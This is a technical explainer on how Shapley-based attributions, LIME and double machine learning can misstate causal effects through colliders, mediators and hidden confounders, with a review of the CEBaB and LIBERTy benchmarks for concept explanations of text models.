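Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 g with a standard deviation of 25 g, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake at one breakfast has no effect on whether someone has diabetes. Glucose is a collider because both carbohydrate intake and diabetes raise it.

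A model that predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrate should nevertheless use both. With *σ* as the logistic function, the exact probability is approximately

$$P(\text{diabetes}) = \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(\text{glucose} - 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrate} - 109.3)\bigr)$$

The next table applies this to three patients, each with a glucose reading of 130. It also shows carbohydrate's score under three versions of the Shapley value, calculated from the equations above.

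| | 20 g | 60 g | 110 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected glucose without diabetes | 93 | 109 | 129 |
| Expected glucose with diabetes | 133 | 149 | 169 |
| Probability of diabetes | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.0001 |
| Carbohydrate score, conditional SHAP | 0.41 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Carbohydrate score, causal Shapley | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Carbohydrate score, cc-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A glucose reading of 130 after a large breakfast is what we would expect from a healthy patient, but the same reading after a small breakfast is hard to explain without diabetes. At a given glucose level, more carbohydrate therefore lowers the predicted probability of diabetes, and someone who saw only the SHAP scores might conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

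The same bias can give a real cause an attribution with the wrong sign. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, increasing body mass index from 25 to 35 raises the risk of diabetes from 12% to 27%. Body mass index and diabetes each raise two blood sugar measurements, and the model predicts diabetes from body mass index and both measurements. The ordinary Shapley values for body mass index are mostly negative when the index is high, which wrongly suggests that being heavier protects against diabetes.

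### How cc-Shapley removes the false score

Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley (short for causal context Shapley), treats the feature we are scoring differently from the features that are already known. It observes the first and sets the others by intervention:

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S} w(S)\,\bigl(E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]\bigr)$$

Here *S* runs over the sets of other features, and *w(S)* is the usual Shapley weight. Carbohydrate has two terms. The first is zero because, with no other feature known, the probability of diabetes is 15% at every level of carbohydrate. The second term sets glucose to 130 from outside, for example with a drip. The reading then no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate still does not change the probability of diabetes, and this term is also zero.

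For glucose, the context is carbohydrate. Nothing in the graph causes carbohydrate, so setting it is the same as observing it, and the method can still use breakfast to interpret the glucose reading. The method now assigns the value of knowing about breakfast to glucose alone. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always scores zero if the graph implies it is unrelated to the outcome.

Causal Shapley values use interventions too, but they explain the model's output instead of diabetes itself. If we set carbohydrate first, glucose responds to it and the average prediction stays at 15%, so carbohydrate adds nothing. If we set glucose to 130 first, carbohydrate keeps its usual distribution and the average prediction is 38%. Setting carbohydrate to 20 g then raises the prediction to 99%. The model still uses the reading of 130 as evidence about the patient, although we set it. Averaging carbohydrate's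 contributions of 0 and 61 points across the two orders gives it a score of 0.31.

Do-Shapley values are zero for both features because neither causes diabetes. The high cc-Shapley score for glucose therefore measures how informative glucose is about diabetes rather than its effect on diabetes. This makes the score useful for diagnosis but not for choosing a treatment. A benchmark based on effects on the outcome would count the score as an error.

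The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the patient who ate 20 g, the prediction is 0.84 above average, but glucose scores 0.44 and carbohydrate scores zero. Conditional SHAP assigns the missing 0.41 (the figures are rounded) to carbohydrate.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea behind the method on 3,000 random linear models with eight features. They measured how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature as context. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, conditioning on it usually changed the coefficient substantially, but intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. They learned the causal graphs from the data, but under favourable conditions, with linear models, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes.

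The real-data test of cc-Shapley used measurements of eight proteins in cells, with a causal graph from earlier research. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA. On its own, a higher level of the protein PKC went with slightly more PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley kept the slight positive relationship. Ordinary Shapley values were also negative for many high levels of the protein P38, and cc-Shapley again stayed closer to the relationship between P38 and PKA alone. The two methods gave similar results for a fourth protein, Jnk.

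This is consistent with collider bias, because the graph contains several colliders between these proteins and PKA. But it doesn't show that the cc-Shapley scores are right, because nobody knows the correct scores, and agreement with a one-feature analysis is a weak test of a method meant to go beyond such analyses. Martin and Haufe also calculated both sets of scores on data simulated from a causal model they had fitted to the measurements, so errors in that model or its graph would affect both sets.

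The method also takes a lot of computation. With eight features, each feature has 128 possible contexts, and each context requires fitting two models. That is up to 2,048 models, though some can be reused.

### Whether the negative score is an error

The negative score for carbohydrate correctly describes the model. If we keep glucose at 130 and change the carbohydrate entry from 20 g to 110 g, the predicted probability falls from 99% to almost zero. A doctor would reason the same way, and a patient who wants to know why a high reading did not lead to a diagnosis should be told about the large breakfast. Setting the score to zero would hide information that the model has good reason to use.

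Haufe and colleagues reply that faithfulness to the model is not enough for most uses of explanations, such as scientific discovery or identifying treatment targets. Those uses require the highlighted features to be related to the outcome.

Even as an explanation of the model, the negative score is correct only as a direct effect. The patient who ate 60 g had a reading of 130 and a predicted probability of 21%. If we change only the carbohydrate entry to 20 g, the prediction rises to 99%. But if the patient had actually eaten 20 g, glucose would have been 16 points lower, at 114, and the prediction would still have been 21%. The model subtracts exactly the amount that breakfast adds to the glucose reading, so the total effect of breakfast on its prediction is zero for every patient. A benchmark that used total effects on the model would therefore count the causal Shapley score as an error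 too, while the simple difference in average predictions under do(carbohydrate) would correctly be zero.

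## Finding errors caused by upstream causes and hidden confounders

Marginal SHAP and LIME can assign no importance to the best feature to change when that feature affects the outcome only through other features the model also receives. Causes missing from the data lead to a different error, which can make a helpful feature look harmful.

### Missing credit for upstream causes

Suppose a farmer's watering affects soil moisture, which affects crop yield:

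$$\text{moisture} = 3 \times \text{watering} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{yield} = 2 \times \text{moisture} + \text{noise}$$

One more litre of water raises the yield by 3 × 2 = 6 kg. But once we know the soil moisture, knowing the amount of watering doesn't help us predict the yield. With enough data on both features, a linear model therefore learns yield = 2 × moisture, with a coefficient of zero for watering.

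For a plot that gets 1 litre more water than average and is 3 points moister than average, marginal SHAP gives watering a score of 0 and moisture a score of 6, while LIME without bins gives them slopes of 0 and 2. The zeros are correct as direct effects on the model, because neither method changes moisture in response to watering. But a farmer who used them to decide what to do would ignore watering, the only one of the two features he can set directly.

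If we drop moisture and retrain, the model learns yield = 6 × watering, and watering gets all the credit. But dropping moisture can cause errors elsewhere. Suppose farmers put more fertiliser on moister plots, although fertiliser has no effect on this crop:

$$\text{fertiliser} = 0.5 \times \text{moisture} + \text{noise}$$

The table shows the coefficients of linear models fitted to a large sample when the noise in moisture and fertiliser each has a variance of 1.

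| Model's inputs | Watering | Moisture | Fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering, moisture | 0 | 2 | – |
| Watering | 6 | – | – |
| Watering, moisture, fertiliser | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Watering, fertiliser | 4.8 | – | 0.8 |
| True total effect on yield | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Without moisture as an input, the model uses fertiliser as a proxy for it, so fertiliser appears to work even though it has no effect, and the effect attributed to watering falls by a fifth. Moisture is a mediator for watering but a confounder for fertiliser, so, as in the salary example, no single model gets both effects right.

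Causal Shapley values let us keep moisture in the model, but they split the credit, as in the bicycle example, so watering and moisture would get 3 each. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns credit to the arrows of the graph and aims to count each influence towards the feature where it starts. On that principle, watering would get all 6, because this plot is exactly as moist as its watering predicts.

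Medical researchers often judge genes by how much they improve a model that already includes clinical features. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, warn that this can make genes look irrelevant if they act partly through the state of the disease. They propose asymmetric Shapley values, which add genes to the model first, and apply them to data from 845 colorectal cancer patients. In a small simulation, genes were half as important as disease state with symmetric values and twice as important with asymmetric ones. This difference comes entirely from assuming that genes affect disease state and not the reverse, an assumption that can't be tested using the scores.

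The same problem arises when an upstream feature is a protected characteristic, such as race. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) studied 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State, where lenders' denial rates differed by 7.9 percentage points between racial groups. It estimates that 77% of this gap runs through financial features such as debt relative to income, and that SHAP doesn't credit this part to race. SHAP can miss such indirect effects, but the 77% is doubtful because the paper's causal graph includes hidden factors, such as inherited wealth, that affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions. Comparing applicants with equal finances then links race to those hidden factors, just as comparing equally qualified men and women did in Pearl's hiring example.

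### The subscription-renewal simulation

A simulation in the SHAP documentation produces several of these errors at once. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and trained an XGBoost model on eight features to predict who would renew a subscription. The model did not receive two other variables, how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs they run into.

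| Variable | What it directly affects |
|---|---|
| Product need (hidden) | Renewal, discount, monthly usage, bugs reported |
| Bugs faced (hidden) | Renewal, bugs reported |
| Monthly usage | Renewal, ad spend, bugs faced |
| Time since last upgrade | Renewal, ad spend |
| Sales calls | Renewal, product need, interactions |
| Interactions | Renewal |
| Economy | Renewal |
| Discount | Renewal |
| Ad spend | Nothing |
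| Bugs reported | Nothing |

SHAP ranks discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the three most important features. In the simulation's equations, ad spend and bugs reported have no effect on renewal, and discount has only a small one. The largest possible discount, 50%, raises the log odds of renewal by 0.175, while one more unit of product need raises them by about 1.26.

To find the true effects, Dillon and colleagues set each feature to a series of values, reran the simulation with the same random numbers and averaged the renewals. They plotted the resulting curves over the SHAP values, so the standard for comparison is each feature's total effect on the outcome. The code gives SHAP no background data, so it computes path-dependent tree SHAP values rather than marginal ones.

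The true curve for ad spend is flat, but its SHAP values rise with spending. The company spends more on customers who use the product heavily or upgraded recently, and both groups are more likely to renew. Ad spend therefore reflects both of these causes in one number, and XGBoost, which favours simple models, partly uses it in their place. This error is easy to miss because people expect advertising to work.

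The true causal curve for discounts rises slightly, while the SHAP values fall. Sales staff offer the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested, and many of those customers leave anyway. Product need is not among the model's inputs, so the model uses a large discount as a proxy for low need.

Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. The SHAP values nevertheless rise with the number of reports, so engineers who read them as causal effects would wrongly conclude that adding bugs increases renewals. The values rise because customers who need the product use it more, so they find more bugs, and they are also more likely to report the bugs they find.

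The scores for the economy are accurate because it is independent of the other features and of the hidden variables. The scores for sales calls are too small. Each call raises a customer's log odds of renewal by about 0.27, but only 0.035 of that is direct. About 0.105 comes through interactions and 0.126 through product need. Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, and its SHAP values were closer to the true curve. Retraining helps here because nothing in the graph affects sales calls. For ad spend, a model trained on ad spend alone would make the error worse.

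### How a hidden confounder reverses a sign

A simpler version of the discount example shows how the sign changes. Suppose

$$\text{renewal score} = 1 \times \text{discount} + 3 \times \text{need} + \text{noise}$$

and customers with one more unit of discount have, on average, 0.5 units less need. If we compare customers without knowing their need, the apparent effect of a discount is

$$1 + 3 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$$

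A model trained without the need variable learns a coefficient of −0.5 for discount, although the true effect is 1, and marginal SHAP values reflect this wrong coefficient. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The estimated effect turns negative whenever each extra unit of discount is associated with a drop in need of more than a third of a unit, because the loss from lower need is then larger than the discount's benefit.

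Even an imprecise measure of need reduces the error. Suppose a customer survey measures need with random error, and the error has the same variance as the part of need that discounts don't predict. Adding the survey result to the model raises the discount's coefficient from −0.5 to 0.25, which has the right sign but is only a quarter of the true effect. If the company gave out discounts at random, discounts would be unrelated to need, and a simple comparison would give the correct answer of 1.

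Some hidden confounders do less harm. Parafita and colleagues simulated data in which two features shared a hidden cause, and they could still use the causal graph to compute do-Shapley values. Marginal and conditional SHAP both misrepresented the process, although conditional SHAP came closer. The graph doesn't make this computation possible in the discount example, because need affects both the discount and the outcome, and the discount directly affects the outcome. Jung and colleagues' condition for do-Shapley values rules out this situation.

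### Double machine learning

Double machine learning estimates how one feature affects the outcome after accounting for other features, called controls. It uses machine-learning models as tools and does not explain any particular model. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, describe a common version, which assumes that

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + \text{noise}$$

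Here *D* is the feature, *θ* is its effect, *X* contains the controls and *g* can be any function. The procedure is:

1. Split the data into several parts, such as five.
2. Set one part aside. On the rest, train one model to predict the feature from the controls and another to predict the outcome from the controls.
3. In the part set aside, subtract the predictions from the actual values. The remainders are called residuals.
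4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each part.
5. Fit a line that predicts the outcome residuals from the feature residuals. Its slope is the estimate of *θ*.

Removing the controls' influence from both the feature and the outcome makes the estimate less sensitive to prediction errors. The error in *θ* depends on products of the models' errors, so if each model is off by about a tenth, the estimate is off by roughly a hundredth. Splitting the data matters because a flexible model can memorise the rows it was trained on, which distorts the residuals for those rows. Ahrens and colleagues tested a related method on simulated data with a true effect of zero. Boosted trees gave an average estimate of 0.37 without splitting and −0.02 with it.

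Double machine learning corrects the ad spend error. Dillon and colleagues used the other seven features as controls and found no evidence of an effect (*p* = 0.85). If the first model's predictions were perfect, the only variation left in ad spend would come from a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, which is unrelated to renewal.

The method fails for discounts, where it estimates a large negative effect even with all seven controls, because it can't remove the influence of product need, which isn't in the data. Bugs reported has the same problem. For sales calls, the result depends on whether the analyst controls for interactions. Controlling for them leaves out the effect that passes through them, so an estimate of the total effect has to omit that control.

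Dillon and colleagues suggest that it is generally safer to include a control when in doubt, because a missing confounder can create an effect that doesn't exist, while an unnecessary control tends to hide or split a real one. This advice is risky if the control might be a collider. Suppose a discount raises a customer's spending by 1, and a satisfaction score is the sum of the discount, the spending and some noise. If the noise in the score has the same variance as the noise in spending, controlling for satisfaction reduces the estimated effect of the discount from 1 to 0. If the noise in spending has the larger variance, the estimate becomes negative.

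*Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* (Hünermund, Louw and Caspi, 2021) shows that even a few bad controls can seriously bias double machine learning, so analysts can't give it every available column. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) adds that analysts have to use their knowledge of the subject to identify harmful controls and missing confounders.

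### Two tests on real data

Randomised experiments provide a true effect to compare estimates with. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. They ignored the randomised control groups and applied double machine learning to the remaining users, comparing those who saw an ad with those who did not. They had more than 5,000 features about each user.

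| Outcome | Median increase in the experiments | Median estimate from double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% |
| Late steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% |

The estimates were far too high. Facebook chooses who sees an ad through auctions that account for how likely each user is to respond, and it doesn't keep all the details of those auctions. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the method, because even thousands of features left out some of the information that determined who saw the ads.

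In *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, Gupta and Surendran (2025) analysed sales data from 2019 to 2024 at the home-improvement chain Lowe's, with no experiment to check their results against. SHAP ranked sellers' unresponsiveness among the three most important features. Gupta and Surendran then used double machine learning to estimate its effect on sales. Unresponsiveness appeared to increase sales when they controlled only for negative customer perception, but the estimated effect became negative when they also controlled for underperforming products and out-of-stock items.

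Gupta and Surendran call the negative sign correct because they expected it. It probably is, but the study shows only that the sign depends on the controls. An analyst who keeps adding controls until the sign looks right will always confirm what they already believed. The choice of features also raises doubts. Slow replies may well cause negative perceptions, in which case controlling for perception removes part of the effect. Before the analysis, Gupta and Surendran also reduced 64 columns to seven by deleting features that correlated above 0.3 with another feature. Confounders must be related to unresponsiveness, so this step may have deleted some of the features they most needed to control for.

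### What ConfoundingSHAP measures

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use the Shapley formula to measure how much each recorded feature confounds the effect of a treatment. The payoff of a set of features *S* is *v(S)* = −*b(S)*, where *b(S)* is the average bias that remains if we control only for that set:

$$b(S) = E\bigl[E[Y \mid A=1, X_S] - E[Y \mid A=0, X_S]\bigr] - E[\tau(X)]$$

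*A* is 1 for treated cases and 0 for untreated ones, and *τ(X)* is the estimated effect when we control for every recorded feature. The scores add up to the raw comparison minus the fully controlled one. If the discount in the simple example is a yes-or-no treatment and need is recorded, the raw comparison gives −0.5 and the controlled one gives 1, so need gets a score of −1.5, which is the full bias.

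The method worked well when the confounders were known. In simulated data with 17 features, the five true confounders ranked in the top five across repeated runs. Brockschmidt and colleagues also used data on 1,054 patients from an HIV trial that assigned treatments at random, so the scores should have been zero, and they were close to it. When the researchers replaced the treatments and outcomes with simulated ones that depended on five of the patients' features, those features got the largest scores.

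ConfoundingSHAP can't detect confounders that nobody recorded. Without data on need, even the fully controlled comparison gives −0.5, the same as the raw comparison, so every score is zero and the data look free of confounding. Low scores are reassuring only if we already have good reason to think the important confounders are in the data.

The method can also miss confounders that are in the data. Brockschmidt and colleagues describe two features whose biases cancel out in the raw comparison. Controlling for only the first leaves a bias of 0.10, and controlling for only the second leaves 0.33. The Shapley formula gives the features scores of 0.12 and −0.12, so the method reveals a problem that the raw comparison hides. But if the two remaining biases were equal, both scores would be zero.

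The opposite error can occur when the treatment affects a feature. Suppose the treatment is extra watering and we record soil moisture as a feature. The raw comparison correctly gives 6 kg, but controlling for moisture gives 0. ConfoundingSHAP would then give moisture a score of 6, making a mediator look like a strong confounder. Brockschmidt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every feature was measured before treatment, which users have to check.

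## Testing methods on text classifiers and language models

SHAP and LIME can score every word in a text, but people rarely want to know about single words. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". Deleting "excellent" weakens the praise for both the food and the decor, so the effect of the word is not the effect of either one alone. In longer texts, a single concept may also appear in several places. A job applicant's education may show in the name of a degree, a mention of a thesis and a list of courses, and deleting any one of these leaves the others in place.

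Researchers who compare explanations of text models with causal effects often study the effects of concepts, such as food quality or an applicant's education. Changing a concept can mean rewriting a phrase or the whole text.

### Concept effects and how to score them

Let *f* be a model that gives a probability for each class, and *x* a text in which a concept *C* has the value *c*. Let *x′* be the text that the same writer would have produced in the same circumstances if the concept had been *c′*. The individual causal concept effect is

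$$f(x') - f(x)$$

The average causal concept effect is the total effect on the model, but for a concept instead of a feature. Both effects have one number per class. Suppose a model classifies job applicants as weak, qualified or outstanding. It gives one applicant with a bachelor's degree probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With a master's degree, the same applicant would get 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the individual effect is (−0.3, 0, 0.3). If the effect on a second applicant is (−0.1, 0, 0.1), the average over the two is (−0.2, 0, 0.2).

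Error distance measures how far an explanation's estimate is from the true effect, and is the mean of three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects and ranges from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). Straight-line distance (L2) compares both direction and size. The third distance, the difference in length, depends only on their sizes. For the first applicant, two possible estimates would score as follows.

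| Estimate | Cosine | Straight-line | Length | Error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| (0.3, 0, −0.3) | 2 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.95 |

The order-faithfulness score measures how often an explanation correctly orders the effects of two changes on each class. Suppose making the first applicant older has a true effect of (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). Subtracting this from the true effect of the master's degree gives (−0.2, −0.05, 0.25). If an explanation estimates (−0.1, 0, 0.1) for the degree and (−0.15, 0.1, 0.05) for age, its difference is (0.05, −0.1, 0.05). The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Random guesses would score about 0.5.

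### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 real reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them so that one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, and left everything else unchanged. This produced a total of 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall star rating. For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the concept had the intended value.

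No concept affects another in CEBaB's causal graph, so direct and total effects are the same. The star ratings also allow effects on the model to be compared with effects on human ratings. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars, and raised the predictions of BERT, a small language model trained on the reviews, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so a perfectly faithful explanation of BERT would overstate how much service affects people's ratings.

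The benchmark compared seven methods:

- Matching finds another review whose predicted concept values are the same as those of the edited text, and compares the model's outputs for the original and the match.
- The S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the concept values, then changes one value. It applies LIME's idea of fitting a simple model to a complex one, but to concepts.
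- CONEXP subtracts the model's average output for reviews with the old value from its average for reviews with the new one, so it conditions on the concept and doesn't adjust for confounders.
- INLP and CausaLM use concept erasure, which removes information about a concept from the model's internal representation of the text and measures how the output changes.
- TCAV finds a direction in that representation that stands for the concept and measures how sensitive the output is to movement along it.
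- ConceptSHAP treats the concepts as players in the Shapley formula. A coalition's payoff is the model's output when the representation keeps only the directions for the concepts in the coalition.

The table gives the errors for BERT when it predicted one to five stars. The random explainer subtracts one random set of probabilities from another.

| Method | Concept information for each case | Cosine | Straight-line | Length | Mean |
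|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | All predicted values and the change | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | All predicted values and the change | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | None | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CONEXP | The change | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | None | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | None | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | None | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
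| ConceptSHAP | None | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that matching, which they had included as a simple baseline, did best. But its mean error across all four models, three versions of the rating task and three distances is only slightly lower than the S-Learner's (0.51 compared with 0.52). That lead comes entirely from the version with two classes.

The ranking also depends heavily on the information available to each method. ConceptSHAP's scores don't depend on the new value of the concept, so if a review doesn't mention the food, ConceptSHAP gives the same score for adding praise as for adding a complaint, even though the two have opposite effects. In this test, its direction for food also separated reviews that mention food from those that don't, instead of good food from bad. These limitations could explain why it did worse than random on two of the three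 distances, so the result is weak evidence about Shapley values for concepts in general.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

A language model can also write the edited review. Gat and colleagues tested this on CEBaB in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. They told the writing model which concept to change and which to leave alone, then compared the explained model's outputs for the two texts. The average error over five explained models was between 0.28 and 0.32, depending on the writing model, compared with 0.52 to 0.70 for matching with a single review.

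T5, a small model that Gat and colleagues had trained on CEBaB's human edits, generated the best texts. It did slightly better than ChatGPT, which suggests that imitating the people who wrote the reference texts helps.

Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating counterfactuals, so Gat and colleagues also trained a better matcher. It learned to place a review close to counterfactuals that ChatGPT had written for it and far from texts in which the wrong concept had changed. Its error was 0.52, the lowest of any matching method. The error fell to 0.09 when the researchers added the true human edits to the pool of possible matches, which suggests that the matcher could identify good matches but the ordinary pool rarely contained any.

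Another matcher, trained to predict the star rating, had an error of 0.66, the same as choosing at random among reviews with the new concept value. This is probably because it matches reviews that have similar ratings. If the food changes from good to bad, the closest match may be a review with bad food but wonderful service and the same rating, which hides the effect of the food.

Gat and colleagues prove that approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects correctly, while methods that ignore causes can fail to do so. The proof assumes that the model's average output is the same for the approximate texts as under the true intervention. Only testing can show whether texts written by a language model meet this condition.

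### How LIBERTy generates its texts

Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy to provide such a test. Each of its three datasets has a structural causal model, and a language model writes the texts.

| Dataset | Text | Model predicts | Causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | Seven concepts, such as department and seniority, affect the risk |
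| Disease | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | The disease causes seven symptoms, and two of them also affect headache |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant | Gender, race and age affect education, which affects quality both directly and through other concepts |

The researchers generated each pair of texts in four steps:

1. Draw the concept values from the equations and record the noise.
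2. Choose a persona, with details such as a job and hobbies, and a template for the structure of the text.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text from these materials, with its randomness turned off.
4. Change one concept, recalculate everything downstream with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template.

These are structural counterfactuals, and the researchers don't have to infer the noise because they recorded it. They had to turn off GPT-4o's randomness because they could not otherwise hold its random word choices fixed between the two texts.

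In the CV data, for example,

$$\text{education} = 0.4 \times (\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \text{noise}$$

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. For a white woman aged 33 to 44, race is 2, age is 1 and gender is 0. If her noise is zero, the formula gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. With gender set to 1, it gives 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The counterfactual statement therefore describes a man with a master's degree. Someone who only changed "woman" to "man" in the original would measure the direct effect of gender, while LIBERTy's standard is the total effect.

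### Results for individual cases

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They trained three (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen2.5) on the generated texts and used the other two (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) without further training. Seven of the methods gave scores for individual cases.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
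| Fine-tuned matching | Matches texts that look similar to a model trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Matches predicted probabilities for all the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Matches predicted concept values exactly, if possible | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence matching | Matches texts with similar meanings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Pretrained matching | Matches texts that look similar to a general language model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
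| Written counterfactuals | Has Gemini-1.5-Pro edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Erases the concept from the model's representation | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The LEACE figures cover only the three trained models and only the disease data, because erasing a symptom has a clear meaning, unlike erasing someone's age.

Fine-tuned matching had an advantage in explaining DeBERTa, one of the five models, because the matcher is itself a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label. Its error was 0.16 on DeBERTa and 0.48 on GPT-4o. Without the DeBERTa results, its average error rises to 0.39, still lower than 0.46 for ConVecs and 0.56 for written counterfactuals.

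Written counterfactuals sometimes score far below random guessing on order-faithfulness, as with Llama on the disease data (0.10). This is probably because of ties. If two edits both leave Llama's output unchanged, their estimated effects are equal, and the measure presumably counts this as an error when the true effects differ. Ties should be rarer for the matching methods, which average over three matches. But ties can't explain the whole gap between the methods. On the three trained models, where exact ties should be less common, written counterfactuals still averaged only 0.56, compared with 0.81 for fine-tuned matching.

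### Why written counterfactuals won on CEBaB and lost on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. In CEBaB, people wrote these texts by editing existing reviews, which a language model can imitate well. In LIBERTy, the reference texts come from equations that the editing model had no access to. Matching does better there because the matches come from the same equations.

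This explanation could mean that the editing model fails to change the downstream concepts. If that were the main problem, written counterfactuals should have the lowest error on the disease data, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom. But their error was highest there, at 0.67, compared with 0.47 on workplace violence and 0.52 on CVs.

Better instructions about causes did not help much either. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CV data and the three trained models. They say the best prompt specified which concepts Gemini should hold fixed and which the change might affect. But in their table, a prompt called "Fix All" did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 instead of 0.54. Despite its name, the published wording of that prompt allows other concepts to change, so the test doesn't show whether holding them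 fixed would help. All four prompts had errors between 0.54 and 0.59, about twice the 0.28 for fine-tuned matching on the same models and data.

A difference in writing style is another possibility. GPT-4o wrote both the originals and the reference counterfactuals, while Gemini wrote the edits. The two models may describe a mild or a strong fever differently, and a classifier trained on texts by GPT-4o may respond to GPT-4o's usual phrases. Matching avoids this problem because GPT-4o wrote every match.

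A second benchmark by Gat and colleagues supports the idea that similarity to the reference matters. They had GPT-4 edit 500 tweets to change the author's apparent age, gender or job, and used these edits as the reference. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for matching, so editing also beat matching when a language model wrote the reference edits. However, matching was at a disadvantage in this test because the available matches were about different subjects from the tweets.

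Style can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o wasn't trained on LIBERTy's texts and the results for it are mixed. Written counterfactuals had the lowest error of any method for GPT-4o on CVs (0.43, compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching) but an error of 0.79 on the disease data. It would help to have GPT-4o make the edits itself and to report errors separately for concepts with no downstream effects.

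If a person changes only what a CEBaB review says about the food, the change in the model's output is a real effect of that edit. Toker and colleagues therefore go too far when they also argue that CEBaB measures how well a method mimics human editing and not causal effects. When concepts affect one another, a careful edit of one concept gives its direct effect, while LIBERTy's equations give its total effect.

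The success of fine-tuned matching is also hard to explain. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the label helps the matcher find meaningful neighbours, but a similar matcher was no better than random on CEBaB. Anyone who wants to use this method on new data should test it there first.

### How well ConceptSHAP ranks concepts

LIBERTy tests ConceptSHAP only on its overall ranking of concepts. A concept's true importance is the sum of its absolute average effects over all classes, averaged over the possible changes to that concept. The score is the share of concept pairs that a method orders correctly. ConceptSHAP needs access to a model's internal representation, so the researchers ran it only on the three trained models, and the table gives averages for those three.

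| Method | Workplace violence | Disease | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Written counterfactuals | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| LEACE | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

A random ranking would get half the pairs right on average, so ConceptSHAP did no better than chance. Its result for any one model is imprecise, because seven concepts form only 21 pairs and random rankings often score between 0.34 and 0.66. But ConceptSHAP averaged below 0.5 on all three datasets.

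ConceptSHAP scores low partly because it measures how much each concept contributes to the model's accuracy rather than the concept's total effect, and it doesn't use a causal graph. Gender adds little accuracy to a model that already uses education, even if changing an applicant's gender would have changed their education. The low scores are good evidence against using ConceptSHAP to rank total effects, but they don't show that it's bad at measuring contributions to accuracy.

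### Synthetic texts, invented graphs and older models

When GPT-4o rewrites a text, it can change more than the concepts. In one published pair, the applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions leading teams, which the original does not. If a model rates the new statement higher, the leadership experience may be the reason, but LIBERTy counts the whole difference as an effect of background. The text can also leave a concept out. Human checkers found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the CVs.

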